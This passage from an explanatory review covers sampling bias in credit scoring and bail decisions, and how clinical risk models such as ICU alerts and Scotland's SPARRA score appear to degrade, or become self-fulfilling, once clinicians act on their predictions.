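*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) checks such methods against real outcomes. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random, including ones it would normally have refused. Of these loans, 66% went bad, meaning that the borrower was behind on payments for at least three months in a row. Of the 39,579 loans approved in the ordinary way, 39% went bad. The random sample was expensive because it contained about 530 more bad loans than the same number of ordinary loans would have.

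The researchers first measured the error in ordinary validation. They trained scorecards on some of the accepted applicants, tested them on others, and compared the results with performance on the random sample. The AUROC estimate from ordinary validation was typically off by 0.123, a large error for a scorecard that scored about 0.80. Among the 20% to 40% of applicants whom the scorecard rated safest, the true default rate was about 24%, and the estimate was typically off by 3.6 percentage points. A lender that relied on such optimistic estimates would see more of its new loans default than it had planned for.

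A correction called Bayesian evaluation puts the refused applicants back into the test. It assigns each one a random label, using the default probability from an earlier scorecard. It then measures the new scorecard on accepted and refused applicants together and averages the results over many draws. This cut the typical error in AUROC from 0.123 to 0.011 and the error in the default rate from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. Reweighting the accepted applicants slightly increased the AUROC error.

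That result is impressive, but Monedo was a favorable case. Its approvals were fully automated, so decisions probably depended little on information missing from the records. The method also draws its labels from old scores, so a new scorecard can do well partly by matching the old one. In simulations where people overrode the scorecard using a hidden feature, the estimates became less accurate, though they stayed much closer to the truth than those from ordinary validation.

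Kozodoi and colleagues had less success correcting how scorecards are trained. Their method discards the refused applicants least like accepted ones, because guesses about them are unreliable, and also those most like accepted ones, because they add little. A simple model then labels the remaining cases it is most confident about, and a more powerful model trains on the enlarged data. Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion*, are similarly wary of extrapolating to every refused applicant. On the random sample, Kozodoi and colleagues' method raised AUROC from 0.798 to 0.817 and lowered the default rate among the safest-rated applicants from 23.9% to 22.1%. Reweighting, parcelling and the better of two Heckman-style models each raised AUROC by less than 0.006.

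Labelling every refused applicant as a defaulter gave the worst result, an AUROC of 0.668. Monedo had accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If 39% of accepted applicants and 66% of all applicants were bad risks, between 16% and 27% of the people it refused would have repaid.

Measuring how much of the damage a correction repairs requires a scorecard trained on every applicant's true outcome, which nobody has for real applicants. The researchers created one in a simulation with invented applicants. There, training only on accepted applicants raised the default rate by six percentage points, and their method reversed about a quarter of that increase. Heckman's model did better than theirs only when people overrode more than 20% of the scorecard's decisions. The researchers estimated that better training added as much as 2.1 percentage points to a lender's return on each dollar lent, while using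 better evaluation to choose what share of applicants to accept added as much as 5.7 points.

### What lenient judges reveal

Heckman's model works best with a variable that affects the decision but not the outcome. The judge is such a variable when courts assign cases at random, because some judges release more defendants than others. A lenient judge may release a defendant whom a strict judge would have jailed, and researchers can then observe whether the defendant returns for the hearing.

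*The Selective Labels Problem* turns this into a method called contraction. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 1,000 randomly assigned cases. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, of whom 90 fail to appear, and the strict judge releases 700, of whom 56 fail to appear. An algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 900 by risk, and the researcher removes the 200 it ranks riskiest. That leaves 700, the same number the strict judge released. The researcher knows whether each of them appeared, because the lenient judge released them all. If 35 failed to appear, compared with the strict judge's 56, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge.

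The comparison is fair only if the two judges receive similar defendants, which is why random assignment matters. The lenient judge must also have heard enough cases, since all the evidence comes from that judge's releases. Nobody knows how the 100 defendants whom the lenient judge jailed would have behaved if released. If the algorithm would have released some of them, the comparison leaves out part of its performance.

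Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used the differences between judges to study bail in New York City. In their simulation, releasing defendants by predicted risk reduced what they called crime, chiefly failures to appear in court, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The algorithm would have released some people whom the judges had jailed, so the researchers filled in their outcomes from released defendants with similar records. This part of the result depends on the same assumption as reject inference. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* uses the near-random assignment of New York's bail judges to correct an algorithm's training, and the correction made its predictions more accurate.

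Subtracting one judge's results from the other's is valid only if the lenient judge would have released everyone the strict judge did. In the example, the lenient judge released 200 more defendants and had 34 more failures, which would mean that 17% of the additional defendants failed to appear. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* shows how badly this inference can fail, using judges who decide whether people were negligent. One judge finds 590 people out of 1,000 liable and another finds 510. The first correctly finds 240 more negligent people liable and wrongly finds 160 fewer careful people liable, so the two judges differ in accuracy, not just in strictness. A researcher who treated the difference as 80 borderline cases would be wrong about who those people were.

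If every decision-maker uses the same automated score and the same cutoff, nobody releases the cases above that cutoff, so there are no lenient decisions to learn from. Lending Club, an online lender that published its refusals, had a hard minimum credit score. Bücker found that the lowest score among its funded loans in 2014 was 662, and that 66% of the applications it declined were below that. No reweighting of the funded loans can represent those applicants. If the lender had lowered its minimum to 640, it would have learned about people between 640 and 662, but not about anyone lower.

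Loan officers with discretion approve some unpromising cases, but often for reasons missing from the record, so those cases are not typical. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers only by assuming that selection depends on recorded features alone and that every kind of case has a real chance of approval. A strict threshold meets only the first condition, while loan officers with discretion may meet only the second. Randomly assigning cases to different decision-makers avoids this problem, but only for cases that at least one of them would approve. For cases that all the experts would refuse, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes using their agreement to fill in the missing labels, which helps only if they are right when they agree.

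### Bounds that admit ignorance

An analyst who doesn't trust any of these assumptions can still calculate the range of possible answers. The German bank accepted 4,000 of its 9,780 applicants, and 169 of them defaulted. If none of the 5,780 refused applicants would have defaulted, the default rate for all applicants is 169/9,780, or 1.7%. If all of them would have defaulted, the rate is 5,949/9,780, or 60.8%.

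That range is too wide to be of much use, but a limited assumption narrows it. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, uses a bound on the odds of an outcome, meaning its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Let p be the default rate among accepted applicants, and suppose the odds for refused applicants are at most Γ times higher or lower. Their default rate then lies between

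p / (p + Γ(1−p)) and Γp / (1 − p + Γp)

For the bank, p is 4.2%. Mansouri applies the limit separately to applicants with the same recorded features, but treating the whole pool as one group shows how it works:

| Largest difference in odds (Γ) | Default rate among refused | Default rate among all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no difference) | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 2.2% to 8.1% | 3.0% to 6.5% |
| 5 | 0.9% to 18.1% | 2.2% to 12.4% |
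| No limit | 0% to 100% | 1.7% to 60.8% |

The records cannot supply Γ, so the analyst has to choose it from knowledge of the business.

Random assignment can narrow the range without any choice of Γ. In the bail example, the strict judge's cases alone imply that between 5.6% and 35.6% of defendants would fail to appear if all were released. The lenient judge's cases narrow this to between 9% and 19%, and that range applies to both judges' defendants because the two groups are similar. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) derives bounds from differences between decision-makers and proves that these bounds are as tight as the data and assumptions allow.

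Bounds can also cast doubt on conclusions that looked secure. Bücker examined nine scorecard coefficients that were statistically significant among the bank's accepted existing customers. He assumed that an applicant who would repay could be up to 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as one with the same recorded features who would default. Under that assumption, only one of the nine coefficients, for the lowest class of credit bureau rating, could still be identified as positive or negative at 95% confidence.

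### When only an experiment will do

Inference is enough when every answer within the bounds leads to the same decision. If the German bank could tolerate a default rate of 15% among all its applicants and was confident that Γ was no more than 5, it would not need to know whether the true rate was 3% or 12%. Inference can also work for an automated lender like Monedo, whose decisions depend on recorded features, as long as the applicants in question are similar to some it has accepted.

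Sometimes a lender cannot even tell which of two models is more accurate without outcomes from the applicants it refused. In an example adapted from Mansouri, a lender accepts 100 of 400 applicants, and 50 of them default. One model predicts that everyone will repay and another that everyone will default, so each makes 50 errors on the accepted applicants. If all 300 refused applicants would have repaid, the first model makes 50 errors in total and the second makes 350. If all 300 would have defaulted, the totals are reversed.

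A fairly small experiment can greatly narrow the uncertainty about outcomes. If Monedo accepted 30% of applicants, the middle of its historical range, and 39% of those loans went bad, its ordinary records would show only that the rate for all applicants was between 12% and 82%. The estimate from 1,967 random loans is 66%, give or take about two points. The choice of cases matters too. Mansouri hid the known outcomes of some loans, then revealed those that would most reduce the uncertainty about a model's largest errors. Revealing about 16% of them removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty, compared with 16% when the loans were chosen at random. A lender could use the same ranking to decide which otherwise refused applicants to accept, though it would have to make real loans to learn their outcomes.

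*The Illusion of Improvement* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2026) simulates lenders that deliberately approve some applicants they would otherwise refuse. Approving 2% to 5% of these applicants was enough to show how badly the feedback loop had distorted the scorecard, at almost no cost. These experiments improved the quality of the lender's refusals, but measured accuracy was highest without them, so a lender that chose by accuracy would never have run one.

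## Intensive care models that look worse because patients were saved

A hospital has an outcome for every patient, unlike a lender, which has no repayment records for the applicants it refused. But when staff act on a warning, the outcome reflects their treatment. If they respond to the septic shock alert described by Balcarcel and colleagues and prevent the shock, the alert looks like a false alarm.

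A weather forecast doesn't have this problem, because predicting rain does not change the chance of rain. But a forecast that oil prices will rise can prompt buying that pushes the price up further. Balcarcel and colleagues take this distinction from Yuval Noah Harari's book *Sapiens* and put most intensive care models in the same class as the oil forecast.

*Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, 2019) argues that the better a model and the treatments it prompts work, the faster the model will appear to degrade. Refitting it to new data may not be the best response.

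Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without extra treatment, 40 of the flagged patients and 10 of the others would deteriorate. The table shows what an analyst would find if staff treated all the flagged patients and prevented none, half or all of the deteriorations among them.

| | None prevented | Half prevented | All prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 | 20 | 0 |
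| Other patients who deteriorate | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Apparent precision | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Apparent recall | 80% | 67% | 0% |

The model flags the same 100 people every time.

### Retraining in simulated intensive care

*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much damage this could do to later models. The researchers ran simulations on the records of 130,000 intensive care admissions to two hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They simulated doctors' responses to the models by sometimes changing the recorded outcome to survival when a model correctly predicted a death, as if a doctor had heeded the warning and saved the patient.

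An earlier version, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), reports the assumed share of correct warnings that staff successfully acted on, which was 0%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% or 75%. For the scenario with two models in use at once, the percentages count every correct warning that staff acted on, whether or not the treatment worked. In the other two scenarios, the researchers set each mortality model's threshold to give 90% sensitivity (recall) and measured the effect on specificity.

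| What the hospital does | Published loss | Change at the top of the range, from the 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Retrains a mortality model once after using it | 9% to 39% of specificity | 0.44 to 0.27 |
| Builds a mortality model after using a kidney injury model | 8% to 15% of specificity | 0.63 to 0.54 |
| Uses both models at once | 1% to 28% of effective accuracy | 0.49 to 0.35 |

The losses are relative, so a 39% loss of specificity means a fall of 17 percentage points. Among 1,000 patients who would survive anyway, false alarms would rise from 560 to 730.

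For the retraining scenario, the researchers divided the Boston records into ten periods. They trained a model on one period, simulated its use in the next, retrained it on the altered records and repeated the process. The 39% loss came after a single retraining, when staff saved only 5% of the patients whose deaths the model had correctly predicted. AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Performance mostly stabilized after one or two rounds, and the retrained models tended to underestimate risk.

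The damage is surprisingly large for so few saved patients, and another assumption may explain part of it. In the main simulations of the 2022 version, staff also neglected some patients with low scores, so 1% of the patients the model had correctly rated as safe died. If 100 of 1,000 patients would die without the model, then with 90% recall and 44% specificity, a 5% response saves four or five of them, while about four others die from neglect. The neglected patients looked healthy, so a new model can catch 90% of deaths only by flagging many more healthy-looking people.

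Raising the response from 5% to 50% increased the average loss of specificity across all retrainings only from 20% to 31%. The increase may be small because part of the loss came from neglect, which the researchers held at 1% throughout. But Vaid and colleagues report that retraining harmed the models even with little or no neglect.

In the second scenario, using one model makes another perform worse. Doctors use a model that predicts acute kidney injury, and by preventing some kidney injuries they also prevent deaths that would have followed. The Mount Sinai training data contained 1,074 deaths, 404 of them within 72 hours of a kidney injury. A 5% response removed 18 of those deaths and lowered the new mortality model's specificity from 0.63 to 0.58. A 50% response removed 185 and lowered it to 0.54. An engineer building the mortality model might not know that the kidney model had affected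 the records. Using other models to prevent sepsis or pneumonia would remove more deaths from the same data.

When both models run at once, treatment prompted by one can change a patient's condition and make the other's prediction out of date. If staff acted on 10% of correct warnings, 118 kidney predictions and 141 mortality predictions out of 23,053 became invalid. At 75%, the counts rose to 5,841 and 6,962. Effective accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct and still valid. This measure is harsh because an outdated prediction counts against a model even if it would have come true. Vaid and colleagues recommend issuing new predictions after every change in a patient's treatment.

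These figures depend on assumptions about how often staff will follow a model's recommendations and how well the treatment will work, which Vaid and colleagues acknowledge hospitals rarely know in advance. They found no updating method that worked everywhere. They advise developers to simulate their updating strategy separately at each hospital, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

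### Accuracy in working hospitals

There is good evidence that warnings can change outcomes in hospitals. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020) describes a warning system that 19 hospitals introduced at different times between August 2016 and February 2019. The researchers compared 15,487 hospital stays in which a patient reached the alert threshold while the system was live with 28,462 in which a patient reached it before the system was operating. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the death rate within 30 days of an alert was lower when the system was live. An analyst who looked only at the live alerts would have found that a smaller share of them preceded a death.

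The cause of a fall in measured accuracy is harder to identify. *A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients* describes a model that predicted which patients would avoid serious complications for the next 96 hours. Its AUROC was 0.951 on past patients and 0.868 after clinicians began to see its predictions in May 2020. But the share of patients with complications had also fallen, from 51.6% to 44.0%, and outcomes at the institution had already been improving. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision across levels of recall, rose slightly from 0.886 to 0.908.

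*Prospective validation and real-time implementation* (2026) found a modest fall in AUROC for a model that predicts death after surgery. Clinicians acted on its predictions in some cases, which could have lowered its measured accuracy. The patients also differed, since the original data included outpatients and the new test covered inpatients. Neither study can show how much of the fall, if any, was due to successful treatment.

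### How a good model can score worse than chance

Hospitals usually validate a model by comparing its predictions with what happened to the patients. *Challenges in the Postmarket Surveillance of Clinical Prediction Models* (2025), by Sardar Ansari and colleagues, shows how misleading this can be once clinicians act on the predictions. The researchers simulated extra treatment for patients flagged by an existing model that predicts deterioration, varying how often clinicians gave the treatment and how often it worked. As both rates approached 100%, the model's measured AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, even though the model itself had not changed.

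The result is far worse than random guessing because the model gave low risk scores to nearly all the patients who still deteriorate, while the patients with high scores stay well. A hospital that relied on this result might replace an excellent model.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction. Let A mean that the model raised an alert and D that the patient deteriorated. Let E be the model's effect on the overall rate of deterioration, which is negative if the model helps. Then:

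Precision without the model's influence = P(D | A) − E / P(A)

Recall without the model's influence = 1 − P(D and no alert) / (P(D) − E)

In the 1,000-patient example, preventing half the cases among flagged patients lowers the overall deterioration rate from 5% to 3%, so E is −2%. The corrected precision is 20% + 2%/10% = 40%, and the corrected recall is 1 − 1%/5% = 80%. Both match the table's values for the case where nothing is prevented.

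The hospital cannot observe E, because it doesn't know what the rate would have been without the model. It can estimate E from the effect of the treatment and the number of additional patients who receive it. If treatment lowers a patient's risk by 20 percentage points on average, and the share of patients treated rises by 10 points, the deterioration rate should fall by 2 points. If the effect differs between patients treated before and after the model was introduced, the hospital has to estimate both effects.

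In simulations, the corrected figures closely followed the true ones. The method assumes that the model changes care only through its alerts, and it handles one yes-or-no prediction per patient. Above all, it needs an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect. If treatment really lowers risk by 15 points and the analyst uses 20, the corrected precision in the example is still 40% when it should be 35%. An error in this estimate matters less if the treatment is scarce. In a full intensive care unit, a model can change which patients get a bed but can hardly increase the number who do. If the error is the same before and after the model's introduction, much of it therefore cancels out.

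### Harmful models whose predictions come true

A model can also stay accurate while harming patients. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model for rationing ECMO, a form of life support that puts oxygen into the blood outside the body. The model gives a patient with severe lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival, just below the cutoff. After similar patients have died without ECMO, engineers update the model, and the predicted chance falls to zero. If ECMO improved in the meantime, the hospital would not find out, because it no longer uses ECMO on these patients.

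van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when this can happen. In their main example, a cancer center gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer but wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model to predict six-month survival from how fast the tumor grows. Patients with fast-growing tumors tend to die sooner, so the center stops treating them and continues to treat patients with slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the center has withdrawn it from the people who benefited most.

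As an invented example, suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumors and 100 with fast-growing ones. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 70 patients with slow-growing tumors and 50 with fast-growing ones survive for six months. After the change, 70 and 30 survive. The model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because 20 more of the patients it predicted would die have died.

The mathematical result applies to a simple case with two groups of patients. Doctors treat either everyone or no one before they have the model, and only one group afterward, while the mix of patients stays the same. Treatment changes for just one group, so any change in AUROC must come from that group. Whether a rise is good or bad depends on the old policy and on whom the new policy treats.

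| Patients treated under the model | Treated before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Those with a good predicted outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example is in the first row. A successful septic shock alert resembles the last row, where a fall in AUROC is a sign of benefit, though hospitals already treat some patients with sepsis before they introduce a model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest using the table to look for past harm from models that hospitals introduced without a proper trial, but do not recommend it for approving new models.

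For the radiotherapy policy, AUROC cannot fall as long as treatment doesn't reduce survival in either group. The policy is harmful if the patients who lose treatment would have benefited from it. Neither condition depends on how accurate the model was before use, so good results on past patients, even at other hospitals, do not rule out harm. In numerical tests with ordinary treatment effects, some harmful policies raised AUROC by more than 0.1.

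Calibration, another standard check, has a similar weakness. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match observed rates, so that 40% of patients given a 40% risk go on to have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the setting they study, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for choosing treatment. A model perfectly calibrated in both periods either left treatment unchanged or changed it only for patients on whom treatment had no effect. In the septic shock example, if the model succeeds, its risk estimates should turn out too high.

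According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive performance. A hospital that followed this guidance could keep the radiotherapy model and withdraw a septic shock model that was saving lives.

### Recording who received treatment because of a score

The simplest response is to record which patients received different care because of a prediction. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Akhil Vaid recommends that health systems start doing this promptly. Without such a record, a later engineer can't tell a patient saved by an alert from one who would have survived without it. It is hard to know whether a prediction changed a patient's care, because the doctor may have been about to give the treatment anyway. The 2022 version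 of the simulation warns that hospitals would have to stop using their models until they had software to record how doctors responded.

Vaid and colleagues tested two ways to use the record. In one, engineers drop the patients whose care a correct warning had changed. This removes some misleading labels but also high-risk patients, who were already scarce. If the hospital has not kept accurate records, engineers may have to drop everyone the model flagged. The other method keeps those patients and adds a feature showing that staff acted on a prediction. The models tended to rely too heavily on that feature and did worse on new patients. Both methods helped in some simulations, but neither fully restored performance.

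A model that detects a condition the patient already has largely avoids the problem, because its labels come from inspection and later treatment can't change whether the patient had the condition at the time. It can still spoil the data for other models if it gives the sickest patients priority for treatment and their outcomes improve.

### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

Lenert and colleagues proposed modeling treatments along with the outcome. In *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims* (2019), Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues agreed about the problem but replied that modeling treatments directly is not enough. A doctor deciding whether to intervene needs to know the patient's risk without the intervention, and an ordinary regression that includes treatment as a feature may not give that risk.

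Doctors tend to treat sicker patients. Suppose that 100 patients are severely ill and 100 are mildly ill, but the records don't show which. Treatment halves the risk of deterioration, from 40% to 20% for severe illness and from 10% to 5% for mild illness. Doctors treat 90 of the severely ill patients and 10 of the others. About 18.5% of the treated patients deteriorate, compared with 13% of the untreated, so a model trained on these records would learn to associate treatment with higher risk. Ansari and colleagues note that adding treatment as a feature can therefore make measured performance worse, since the model assigns a higher risk to patients whom treatment has made safer.

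Sperrin and colleagues instead want models to estimate a patient's risk first without treatment and then under each available treatment, an approach called prediction under intervention. For the ECMO patient, a model might give a 9% chance of survival without ECMO and 40% with it (invented figures), so a doctor would have no reason to treat the 9% as a sign that ECMO was futile.

Inverse propensity weighting is one way to estimate the risk without treatment. It uses each untreated patient to represent similar patients who were treated. Like a lender, a hospital has to estimate the probabilities behind the weights, in this case each patient's chance of being treated, and the estimates will be wrong if doctors relied on something missing from the record. Patients may also start treatment after the prediction but before the outcome, often because their condition has changed, so the analyst has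 to model a series of treatment decisions rather than one.

A successful model can also make the weighting impossible. If every patient above a risk threshold receives treatment, there are no untreated patients at that risk to reweight. Lenders with a hard minimum credit score have the same problem. The hospital may still have records from before it introduced the model, but its patients and care may have changed since.

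Researchers use the term "treatment-naive" in two almost opposite senses. Sperrin and colleagues recommend treatment-naive predictions, by which they mean predictions of what would happen without treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues use the term for a model that ignores the effect of treatment, which they call the least desirable option.

### Randomizing the treatment or the model

Hospitals can avoid most of these assumptions by deciding at random who receives an intervention. The University of Michigan's medical center, Michigan Medicine, calls discharged patients to reduce readmissions. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) describes a trial there that randomly assigned 1,518 patients to receive a call or not. One aim was to learn whether a new model from the software company Epic predicts readmission better than the hospital's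 existing risk index. The outcomes of patients who received no call show how well each model predicts readmission when no call is made. Hospitals often choose whom to call by a fixed cutoff, which leaves no randomness for the weighting method to use.

Judging the models only on the patients who received no call wastes the rest of the data. But averaging the results from both groups can favor the wrong model, because a model that gives high scores to the patients whom calls help least will look more accurate than it is. Chen and colleagues weight the patients who received calls to resemble those who would or wouldn't have returned without one. On both synthetic and real data, this method chose the better model more reliably than using the untreated group alone. The weights depend on estimates of each patient's risk and of how much the call helps, but randomization makes those estimates much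 easier to defend.

Withholding treatment for septic shock is hard to justify, but intensive care researchers can randomize access to the model and leave doctors free to treat as they see fit. In a cluster-randomized trial, only some wards, hospitals or clinical teams receive the model. Randomizing whole groups helps because a doctor who sees scores for half of their patients may start treating the other half differently. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this design the best way to show that using a model is safe. Rossetti and colleagues used it to test an early warning system in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (2024).

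The trial compares patients' outcomes, so it can detect both the harm from the radiotherapy model and the benefit of the septic shock alert, regardless of what happens to AUROC. It tests the model together with the staff's response, so if outcomes don't improve, the model may be poor, the staff may be ignoring it, or there may be no effective treatment.

Patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information than an independent patient would. With m patients per ward and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the standard formula for the effective sample size is the total number of patients divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If 20 wards each contribute 500 patients and ρ is only 0.01, the 10,000 patients provide about as much information as 1,670 independent ones. Adding wards helps much more than adding patients to the same wards.

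Balcarcel and colleagues warn that trials are expensive and sometimes unethical, and can take years, by which time the model may need an update and a new trial. Repeated updating is also dangerous, as Scotland's emergency admission score shows. Ansari and colleagues also object to never-ending trials on ethical grounds, because once doctors rely on a model, withholding it from randomly chosen patients may put those patients at risk.

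A cluster trial can also supply the failure examples that a working model removes. On the wards without access, the hospital can run the model but hide its scores from staff, then use the outcomes to check the model and train its successor. The number of patients needed for this is a separate calculation, which researchers have worked through for pre-eclampsia. Doctors on those wards still treat patients they recognize as ill, so the records show the risk under ordinary care, not the risk without any treatment. If ordinary care improves, the hospital will need new records.

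## Scotland's emergency admission score and the danger of replacing it

General practitioners (GPs) in Scotland use SPARRA (Scottish Patients At Risk of Readmission and Admission), a score that estimates a person's risk of an emergency hospital admission within 12 months. The national agency Public Health Scotland calculates it every month for about 80% of residents. The Scottish Government's *SPARRA Made Easy* presents it as a tool for planning the care of people with complex needs. For example, a GP who sees a high score might arrange closer follow-up to prevent an admission.

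Version 3 came into use in 2012, and its formula stayed the same for a decade. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) describe its successor in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*. They trained version 4 on the records of about 4.8 million residents from 2013 to 2018, when GPs across the country could already see version 3 scores.

Version 4 predicts better by the usual measures. Its AUROC is 0.799, compared with 0.781 for version 3, and the 50,000 people it rated at highest risk included about 4,000 more who were later admitted than version 3's top 50,000 did. But the comparison is unfair to version 3, because every admission that GPs prevented by acting on its scores counted as an error. Version 4 learned from records that already included the GPs' response. It also uses richer data and more flexible methods, so the unfair comparison probably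 doesn't explain all of its advantage, but nobody can tell how much it does explain.

### How a risk factor comes to look harmless

Version 4 was trained on patients whom earlier warnings had helped, so like any model trained this way, it can underestimate patients' risk without that help. Suppose version 3 gives a score of 50% to 1,000 patients on a risky combination of medicines, and extra care from their GPs cuts the number who have an emergency admission from 500 to 100. Version 4 then gives such patients a score of 10%. If it replaces version 3, GPs stop the extra care, and 500 of the next 1,000 such patients have an emergency admission.

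Let A be an emergency admission and X a patient's record. Version 3 estimates P(A | X), the risk when GPs have no score (earlier versions of SPARRA covered less than 30% of the population). Version 4 estimates P(A | X, GPs see version 3). If version 4 simply replaces version 3, the relevant risk becomes P(A | X, GPs see version 4), which neither model was trained to predict.

Ordinary testing cannot reveal the problem. Liley and colleagues trained a model on data up to May 2014 and found that it predicted admissions equally well at five later dates, the last in May 2017. This suggests that the model stays accurate as it ages, but GPs had version 3 throughout, so the test could not show what would happen without it.

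The size of the danger depends on how often GPs act on the score and how much their care helps. If they mostly ignore SPARRA, version 4 has almost no bias and version 3 prevented few admissions. In the intensive care simulations, acting successfully on 5% of correct warnings was enough to harm the next model, but that figure may not apply to general practice. Scotland does not collect GP records centrally, apart from prescriptions, so engineers can't identify most of the patients whose care changed because of a score.

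### Retraining round after round

If engineers train version 5 on the 500 admissions that followed the withdrawal of care, it gives these patients a score of 50% again, and version 6 gives them 10%. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson et al., 2021) analyzes this kind of repeated naive updating. The paper assumes that each new model perfectly predicts what happened under the previous one, so any problems come from the updating itself.

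The scores can also settle down if doctors respond gradually. Take a patient with a 50% risk untreated and a 10% risk under full treatment. Suppose GPs do more as the score rises, up to full treatment at a score of 60%, so that below that level

actual risk = 50% − ⅔ × score

Each new model's score equals the actual risk while the previous model was in use. In the table, the all-or-nothing GPs give full treatment when the score is above 30% and none otherwise.

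| Round | Score, gradual response | Actual risk | Score, all-or-nothing response | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 17% | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 17% | 39% | 10% | 50% |
| 3 | 39% | 24% | 50% | 10% |
| 4 | 24% | 34% | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 34% | 27% | 50% | 10% |
| Eventually | 30% | 30% | Never settles | Never settles |

A high score leads to more treatment, which lowers the next score, so the scores overshoot in alternate directions. Liley and colleagues prove that if the actual risk responds smoothly to the score, there is exactly one score at which they could settle. Whether they do depends on how strongly the risk responds near that point. If raising the score by one percentage point lowers the risk by a point or more, the scores eventually alternate between two values, unless they start at exactly the right place. In the example, a one-point increase lowers the risk by only two-thirds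 of a point, so the gap from 30% shrinks by a third each round.

The 30% score is accurate, since 30 out of 100 such patients are admitted. But it prompts only half the full treatment, and the full treatment would have reduced the risk to 10%. An engineer who collected new data and retrained the model would get 30% again and find nothing wrong.

### Why a stable score need not be a good one

Economists studied this problem long before machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast changes the economy and so invalidates itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome responds to it continuously. On a graph of outcome against forecast, an unbroken curve from a forecast of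 0% to 100% must meet the diagonal where the two are equal. The all-or-nothing GPs create a break in the curve at 30%. Scores above 30% lead to a risk of 10% and all other scores lead to a risk of 50%, so no score comes true.

The modern theory, called performative prediction, applies the same idea to whole models. A model is performatively stable if no other model better fits the data that result once people have reacted to it. Retraining converges to such a model if εβ/γ is below 1, where ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes, β how strongly a shift in the data changes the slope of the error function, and γ how sharply that function curves around its minimum. Each round then multiplies the model's distance from the stable one by at most εβ/γ, which is ⅔ in the gradual example. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce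 never contradict them.

A performatively optimal model has the smallest possible error after people react to it, but it may not be stable. In the gradual example, a score of about 36% gives a slightly smaller average squared error than 30% (0.202 instead of 0.210), even though the actual risk is then only 26%. The higher score prompts more treatment, which makes admissions rarer and therefore easier to predict. But 36% is still well below the 60% needed for full treatment. Stability and optimality both concern prediction error, so a model can do well on either while patients go without care they need.

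Stable scores don't always make the best use of limited treatment. Liley and colleagues give an example with two equally common kinds of patient, whose untreated risks are 27% and 73%. The stable scores are 23% and 63%, and 42.8% of all patients have the bad outcome. Giving the two groups scores of 0% and 100%, both false, would use the same amount of treatment but direct all of it to the high-risk group. This would reduce the rate of bad outcomes to 42.3%, or only about five fewer patients in 1,000.

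Naive updating can also make a better method look worse. In another simulation from the same paper, a crude model that could give only two possible scores was off by about 12 percentage points on average. A logistic regression was off by 6 points when nobody intervened, but by about 20 when the researchers trained it after doctors had acted on the crude model's scores. A health service that compared 12 with 20 would go back to the crude method. Fitting both methods to data from the same period avoids this mistake.

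### What recent work on retraining adds

Most convergence results require the model to have only a modest influence on outcomes. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that retraining can settle even when the influence is very strong, if part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model and engineers penalize large predictions. If s is the part that doesn't depend on the model, b the strength of the feedback and δ the size of the penalty, then

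next score = (s + b × current score) / (1 + δ)

This converges when δ is large enough that |b| is less than 1 + δ, and the score settles at s / (1 + δ − b). With s = 50%, b = −⅔ and no penalty, the score settles at 30%, as in the earlier example.

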